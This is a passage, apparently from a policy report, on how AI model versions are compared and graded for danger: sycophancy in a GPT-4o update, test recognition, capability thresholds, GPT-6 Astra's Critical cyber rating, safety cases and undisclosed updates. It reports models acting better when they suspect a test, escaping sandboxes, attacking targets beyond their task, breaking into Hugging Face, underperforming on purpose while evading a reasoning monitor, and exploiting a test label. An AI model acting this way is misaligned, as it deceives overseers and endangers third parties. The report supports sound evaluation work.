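Astra's advantage is about 15 points without the policy but 5 with it, because the policy reduced Sol's failures by more than half and barely affected Astra's. Astra's data leak rate was 4.5% with the policy and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should always publish both kinds of result. They tested four models from 2024 on chemistry questions and on dangerous requests based on those questions. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Testing only knowledge would have made the two models look equally dangerous. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15% of the requests but knew much less than o1, a difference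 that testing only refusals would not have shown.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had passed its tests but made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

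The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so training on their ratings can favour agreement over accuracy.

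OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically identified sycophancy. The tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not measure sycophancy either. OpenAI released the version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague warning, and later called this the wrong decision.

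The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. That night, it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test could not have settled the matter, because flattery can make users like a model more. Testers could check for flattery directly by giving both versions the same dispute twice, once from each person's point of view, and counting whether the newer version sides more often with whoever is asking.

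OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It planned to let some users try versions before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

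OpenAI also admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process. About six months later, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

### When the newer version recognises the test

If newer versions recognise tests more often and behave better in them, they can look safer without being safer.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experimental training run in which recognition of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also altered models' written reasoning to suggest that they were or were not being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested and more when they believed they were not.

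Suppose two versions would each misbehave in 10% of real situations but never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 2% of tests and the new one recognises 20.6%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 9.8% and 7.9%. The new version appears to misbehave about a fifth less, although the two behave the same in real use. If it recognised 50% of tests, its measured rate would be 5%.

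Recent models have reached that level in some tests. According to OpenAI, Apollo found signs of recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at extra-high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Recognition was less common in the simulation of programming work, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. If the models always wrote down their suspicions, recognition could explain only a small part of the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its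 written reasoning than Sol.

Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. For recognising the test to explain the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have to have recognised it and held back in about 85% of the cases in which it would otherwise have broken out. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 suspected tests more often than other recent Claude models, which makes it plausible that recognition explains some of the drop, but not necessarily all of it.

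Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI based its simulation on real tasks from its employees and used another model to judge which continuations were original and which were simulated. That model mistook Astra's simulated version for the original 42.6% of the time. The rate would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable, so the simulation was fairly realistic but could still be detected.

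Another approach is to suppress patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that recognising tests had made the model look better. This method can detect recognition that the model does not write down, but suppressing the patterns may also affect other behaviour.

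Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that nobody could be harmed, the test would overstate the danger in real use. The institute was still investigating this possibility when OpenAI published the results. It also noted that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before exceeding their permissions.

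## Grading how dangerous a version could be

Test scores alone do not show whether a new version needs stronger protection, so the leading developers sort dangerous capabilities into a few levels and set requirements for each level. A model can be at different levels for different dangers. For example, OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

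### From a score to a level

Astra's grade in biology illustrates the steps.

| Step | GPT-6 Astra in biology |
|---|---|
| Scenario of harm | A novice makes a known biological weapon |
| Capability it needs | Finding out why laboratory work has failed, including know-how that people rarely write down |
| Measurable stand-in | 322 questions about problems in virology experiments |
| Threshold | 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile |
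| Safety margin | Refusals count as correct answers, which raises the score from 56% to 63% |
| Decision | Treat the model as High |

The threshold is based on the scores of 36 virologists, who averaged 22%. Only about eight of them scored above 31%, so a different group could have moved the threshold by several points. This makes no difference for Astra, but it would for a version that scored 33%.

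The link between the questions and the harm is weaker. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. In the Boston trial, novices with AI models did only slightly better at most laboratory tasks than those without. A model can therefore do well on questions about laboratory work without making novices much more dangerous.

OpenAI ran three other tests for the High level.

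| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The test of unwritten know-how has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or sidestepped 16 others, and whether it is above or below the threshold depends on how those 16 are scored. Counting them all as correct gives an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some wrong. Running a helpful-only version on the same questions would give a better estimate.

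OpenAI has no fixed formula for combining the four results. It treated Astra as High as a precaution because three of them exceeded their thresholds, although it suspects that two of those three tests are saturated. It said further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

If a model fails a test that is easier than the real task, it probably can't do the real task either, so such a test can rule out a danger. To show that the danger exists, testers need the model to succeed at something about as hard as the real task, and few tests serve both purposes well.

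In an invented example, testers start with a 30% probability that a model has a dangerous capability.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model with the capability passes | 95% | 40% |
| Chance that a model without it passes | 50% | 1% |
| Probability of the capability after a pass | 45% | 94% |
| Probability of the capability after a fail | 4% | 21% |

A model that fails the easy test is almost certainly not dangerous, but passing it only raises the probability of danger from 30% to 45%. A model that passes the hard test is almost certainly dangerous, but one that fails it still has a one in five chance of being dangerous. A developer that ran only the hard test and reported a failure as reassuring would be overlooking that chance.

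OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It acknowledges that when a model fails some tests, this can help rule out that it has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and developers can then neither rule out the danger nor prove it.

OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns helping experts create new threats, are mostly easier than creating such a threat. In one, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and predicts the measurements for the rest. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than designing something new, so a low score suggests that the model is not close to Critical, but a high score would not show that it could design a pathogen.

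The table gives the better result where OpenAI tested both the ordinary Astra and a helpful-only version. In the last test, lower numbers are better.

| Critical test in biology | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells package properly | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which mammals' cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
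| How a virus and its bacterial host evolve | 9.40 | Not given | 12.58 |

Astra reached none of the thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. The thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and it based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A simple baseline scores 0.288 on the test with virus shells, and Astra is about three quarters of the way from that score to the threshold.

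A model's failure on a test of dangerous capabilities rules out the danger only if the model tried to succeed. To check how well Astra could hide a lack of effort, OpenAI told it to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose, so a low score from Astra is less reassuring than the same score from Sol. These results are not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to.

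Faulty tests can also raise scores. OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target. OpenAI had not told the model how many of the five bound to the target, but some interim versions inferred that only one did from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

### Acting before the danger point

A safety margin means that a developer acts before a model reaches the level of real concern. The EU code requires a margin because tests may understate a model's abilities, the model may improve after the assessment, and safeguards may work less well than expected. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

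A developer could work out a safety margin from its own data. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 60 on some test. The measurement could be 4 points too low, and better prompts and tools could add 8 points after release. New versions gain about 2 points a month, and the next full assessment is three months away. The developer should then act at 60 − 4 − 8 − 6 = 42. If it tested every month instead, it could wait until 46. It could also shrink the margin by drawing out more of the model's ability during testing, which would leave fewer gains for others to find.

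Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "alert thresholds" meant to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may run its early-warning tests more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also adjust a threshold after a model has reached it, if it finds that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but a company that did it with every release would no longer have a safety margin. Publishing both the old and new thresholds would let outsiders see whether this was happening.

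OpenAI uses a simpler margin. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

### What the different scales measure

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they did not affect its decisions.

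Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. In April 2026, it introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less extreme risks. So far, these levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as AI research and misalignment. In an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that the new levels should help the company spot such risks sooner.

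Under the EU code, each developer defines its own tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

| Scale | Levels | What a level grades | How the remaining risk comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Capability | A separate report on safeguards, before release for High and during development as well for Critical |
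| Anthropic until February 2026 | AI Safety Levels | The safeguards that a capability calls for | The required safeguards should make the risk acceptable |
| Anthropic since then | Thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons, among others | Capability, and for sabotage also how people use the model | Risk Reports assess the overall risk from its models |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and Critical | Capability without safeguards | A separate decision on whether the residual risk is acceptable |
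| EU code | Tiers that each developer sets | Mainly capability, but estimates of risk can be part of it | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable after safeguards, with a margin |

All these systems consider both capability and remaining risk, but the published level usually reflects only capability. A rise from High to Critical is therefore a reason to examine the safeguards, but it does not measure how much the danger to the public has grown.

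The systems also differ in when they consider the remaining risk. For misuse, Google DeepMind doesn't have to find that its deployment safeguards make the risk acceptable until it wants to release a model externally. It does cover high-risk internal use for models that could speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which makes the case for covering development hard to dispute.

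Developers also differ in what they count as remaining risk. Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can already do and how well their developers protect them, which brings in the moving baseline discussed earlier. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the Tracked levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

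The EU requires an unreached tier, which ensures there is always a further boundary to watch for. This requirement could soon force OpenAI to add a fourth tier for cyberattacks. The third and highest tier in its governance framework repeats its definition of Critical almost word for word, and Astra meets that definition.

Each level also covers a wide range of capability. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still High in the summer. The grades alone would have shown no change between the two models. Publishing the test scores with each grade would show how quickly successive versions were approaching the next level.

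### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level in cybersecurity

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

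Soon after OpenAI adopted these definitions in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that High was vague and that Critical sounded "extremely high". It also warned that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work, a danger that a definition based on automation could miss. Yet OpenAI assigned the Critical level less than 17 months after publishing the definition.

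On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold.

The automated tests alone could not have justified this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. But these vulnerabilities were already public, and in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol did, and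 used two zero-days in the process. This set is still easier than the task in the definition, because it gives the model a known flaw to start from.

The evidence that the danger is present comes from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of the problem. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas or steer the research.

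Astra broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

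Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven challenges are too few to show much, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

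These results show that Astra can do what the definition describes for some hardened systems. The claim that it can do so for "many" systems, and for flaws of "all severity levels", is an extrapolation from a browser, an operating system and Irregular's partial successes. Treating the model as Critical was still sensible, because an attack on critical infrastructure that stronger safeguards could have prevented would be worse than the time and money wasted on unnecessary ones.

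### What the Critical designation changed

OpenAI acted on the "cannot rule out" finding before being sure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypted the weights and monitored every use of the model with tools.

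OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider slowdown, in which the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of further training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run. The company attributed the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face attack, so the pause does not show what the Critical level alone would trigger. Monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the activity it covered.

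OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. It initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and added a monitor that can stop the model if it appears to be acting without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may sometimes flag legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts to get cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. The other safeguards matter because about one in twelve attempts still got past the model.

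It is debatable whether this followed OpenAI's own rule. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements. One defence is that Astra had no Critical designation until 1 September, by which time OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient. But this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, which would have made Astra Critical from 7 August.

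The announcements describe many safeguards but do not set a general Critical standard that later models would also have to meet. Outsiders can therefore see what OpenAI did for Astra but cannot check it against a rule fixed in advance. OpenAI has said its approach must extend beyond the current framework, and a written Critical standard would be an obvious addition.

### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

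Each of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels combined a capability threshold with required safeguards. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic replaced them with thresholds at which a developer should make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. It explained that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. The new approach leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

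As of April 2026, the policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets significant help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources |
| Possible damage | Catastrophic | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters and access controls | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats |
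| Its recommendation for the industry | Argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | Make the same case for stronger actors, with security that would resist well-resourced attackers |

For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends more to the industry than it promises to do alone. Its reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The drawback is that crossing the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to the level of protection it believes the danger requires.

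On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. It wrote in its public log that the change would "better track the threat model of concern", but did not explain there what was wrong with the old wording. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of the policy with each revision, so readers can compare the wordings.

Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. These findings are compatible because the April wording required both significant help and a resulting weapon capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model could speed up an expert team's work on known agents without meeting the second condition.

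When a company rewords a threshold shortly before a release, outsiders cannot tell from the grade alone whether the model would have crossed the old one. Revising a threshold is legitimate when the company has learned more about the threat, and a poorly worded threshold can cause false alarms or miss a real danger. Anthropic could show whether a revision changed the result by grading the first model after it under both wordings, just as testers run the same model on an old benchmark and its replacement.

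### Biosafety levels and safety integrity levels

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, which set the precautions for laboratories that handle microbes. At biosafety level 1, staff work on open benches with microbes that rarely harm healthy adults. At level 4, they handle agents such as the Ebola virus in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply. Biosafety levels do not specify how often containment may fail. They are workable because scientists know from past infections how a microbe spreads, how many people it kills and whether a treatment exists. A new version of an AI model has no such history, and new tools or prompts can make it more capable after the assessment.

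The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, set tolerable failure rates for protective functions, such as shutting down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. A higher level means more reliable protection, so a SIL is closer to a grade for the safeguard than for the hazard.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems that rarely have to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
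|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from a tolerable risk. Suppose the pressure in a reactor becomes dangerous once every 10 years, and the operator accepts an explosion once every 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 500 emergencies, which requires SIL 2.

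A developer could grade an AI filter the same way. If the filter misses one dangerous request in 500, its failure rate appears to meet SIL 2. But an attacker, unlike a pressure surge, searches for weaknesses in the safety system. Once someone finds a jailbreak, the filter may fail almost every time, and the attacker can share the method. IEC 61508 treats design errors, including those in software, differently from random hardware faults. It controls them mainly by prescribing careful development methods, because an average failure rate is of little use for a fault that recurs whenever the same conditions do.

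Testing before a release could not establish the lowest failure rates either. SIL 4 requires dangerous failures to occur less than once in 100 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 34,000 years. A chatbot with a million people using it at any moment would accumulate that many hours in under two weeks, but nearly all of them would be harmless use. Testers would learn little from them about what happens when a skilled group tries to build a weapon.

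### Estimating probability and severity

The EU code asks developers to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, using either numbers or descriptive categories. OpenAI states in its governance framework that it makes such estimates for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control over a model. It is still developing an approach to harmful manipulation. Its published tiers describe capabilities and contain no probabilities.

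OpenAI also uses more than one definition of severity. For its legal duties, it counts risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far less harm than its Preparedness Framework requires. Yet the cyberattack tiers it uses for those duties have nearly the same wording as the framework's High and Critical levels. If OpenAI had set the tiers by calculating expected harm, the lower severity requirement would probably have led to lower thresholds.

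*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from the risk without AI and adds the model's contribution. For example, suppose 50 groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 0.02% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a model without safeguards raises the number of attempts to 60 and doubles the chance of success, the figure rises by 0.014 to 0.024. If safeguards remove 90% of that increase, the model adds 0.0014 successful attacks a year, or about one every 700 years.

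The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If the true chance of success without AI is ten times lower, the model adds one attack every 7,000 years, and if it is ten times higher, one every 70 years. A developer that tolerated one additional attack every 1,000 years could justify either releasing the model or holding it back, depending on a number that hardly anyone can measure. The method is more useful for comparing two versions. If a new version adds twice as much risk as the old one under every plausible starting figure, the developer knows its safeguards have to improve, even though the absolute risk is uncertain.

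*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a compromise along these lines. Developers would state how much risk they consider tolerable and use that figure to help set their capability thresholds. For now, they would base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to measure. Publishing the estimates behind a threshold would make revisions like Anthropic's easier to judge, because readers could see whether the company had changed its view of the threat or how much risk it would accept.

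## Reporting results and tying them to the version in use

Readers can check a developer's claim, such as "version B refuses more harmful requests than version A", only if they know exactly which versions the developer compared, how it tested them and whether version B is the one people use. The last point is the hardest to check from outside, because a provider can change a product without changing its name.

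### What a report needs to contain

This invented entry gives a reader enough to check a claim of change.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact versions | B, snapshot of 3 November, identical to the one on sale, and A, snapshot of 20 August |
| Tests repeated | Refusals, jailbreaks and exploit writing |
| Results carried over | Biology, from A's report, because a quick test showed no gain |
| Settings | Same harness and prompts, highest reasoning effort, filters off |
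| Result | B answered 240 of 4,000 harmful requests (6%) |
| Reference result | A answered 320 of the same 4,000 (8%) in a new run that week |
| Uncertainty | The difference is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.1 |
| Decision | B keeps A's hazard grade, which the developer would raise if B solved 40 of 100 exploit tasks (it solved 31) |

Without the third row, a reader might assume that the developer had run the full biology tests on B.

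*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each. To get any credit for identifying the model, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any of them was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. If none was identical, full credit also requires an estimate of how the tested versions' capabilities differ from those of the released version.

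The standard applies to a single document, so a result that appears only in the predecessor's system card does not count. A developer that carries a result over has to repeat it in the new report. Readers then don't have to piece the evidence together from several cards.

Other criteria cover the step from results to decision. Under these, the developer reports what findings would prove its conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. A developer can leave out details that would help attackers if it shows those details to an independent organisation, which then provides a statement for the report.

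STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a poor test can get full marks if it describes the test well enough for readers to see its flaws. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, notes that several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Publishing more of these details would allow a wider range of experts to suggest improvements.

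The EU code's Model Report, which goes to the AI Office rather than the public, must describe the versions on offer and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification of the risk would no longer hold. These conditions are especially useful for later versions. If, for example, the justification depends on the model solving fewer than 40 of 100 exploit tasks, the developer knows to check that result first after an update.

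### How a safety case changes with an upgrade

Showing that a model is safe enough to use takes an argument as well as a list of results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system; evidence, such as test results; and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

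In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its product produces a working exploit for at most 10 of every 1,000 harmful requests. The developer then replaces the model but keeps the same filter.

| Supporting claim | Does it survive the upgrade? |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 95% of harmful requests | No, because refusals depend on the weights |
| The filter stops 80% of the harmful answers | No, because the new model may word its answers differently |
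| 20% of the answers that get through contain a working exploit | No, because this depends on the model's capability |
| Staff suspend abusive accounts within an hour | Yes, if staffing and the number of alerts stay about the same |
| A rate of 10 in 1,000 is tolerable | Yes, unless the exploits become more harmful or use grows a lot |

With the old model, 50 of 1,000 requests get an answer, 10 of those answers pass the filter and 2 contain a working exploit. Suppose the new model still refuses 95% of requests, but 60% of its answers work and the same filter stops only 60% of them, because the filter's success rate depends partly on the model. The result is 50 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12 working exploits, which breaks the limit. If the developer retested the model but reused the filter's old figure of 80% because its software had not changed, it would calculate 50 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 6 and wrongly keep the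 claim.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a subject for further research. Lee and colleagues have since proposed a reusable pattern for cases that change with the model. Software would link each claim to current test and monitoring results, and a registry would keep the approved versions. This could quickly show that a refusal rate had fallen below 95%, but it would help less with a danger nobody had included in the case. Lee and colleagues also point out that companies building on someone else's model may not control its updates and so may be unable to freeze the system they assessed.

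Another approach is to give the case an expiry date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example in which the main claim covers a system and its updates for three months. A new version could appear in that time, so the claim would also need a limit on how much an update may change. The example is still a draft, and its assessment could show at most that the main claim would follow if the assumptions were true, the evidence satisfactory and the known objections resolved.

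### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A safety case written for a product's release would not cover incidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

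A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety of a training run. The documentation covers alignment training, sandboxes and monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote it then writes a dissent report, which identifies weaknesses in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan to pause all affected runs at once if a new finding, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the argument.

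The last rule ties the argument to the system as it changes, unlike a document written once for a release. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release.

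The dissenters and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, but outside scrutiny is starting to supplement theirs. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion (covertly working against the developer), that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four claims would need new evidence after an upgrade, since even a clean record in internal use would describe only the old model.

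Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

OpenAI has also proposed an industry-wide rule requiring companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI suggests basing these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company has published its own models' values, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also does not capture gains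 from step-by-step reasoning, so two versions with the same value could differ considerably in what they can do.

### The Silent Updates study

Even a complete report is of limited use to people who can't tell whether it describes the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience but is not publicly disclosed. The change may be to the weights, a filter, the system prompt or the rules for choosing which model answers a request.

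Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs (interfaces that let other software use a model), the retirement of old models, links between safety tests and versions, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

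| What the public can find | Companies, of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of how to select a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match a served model to its evaluation | 0 |

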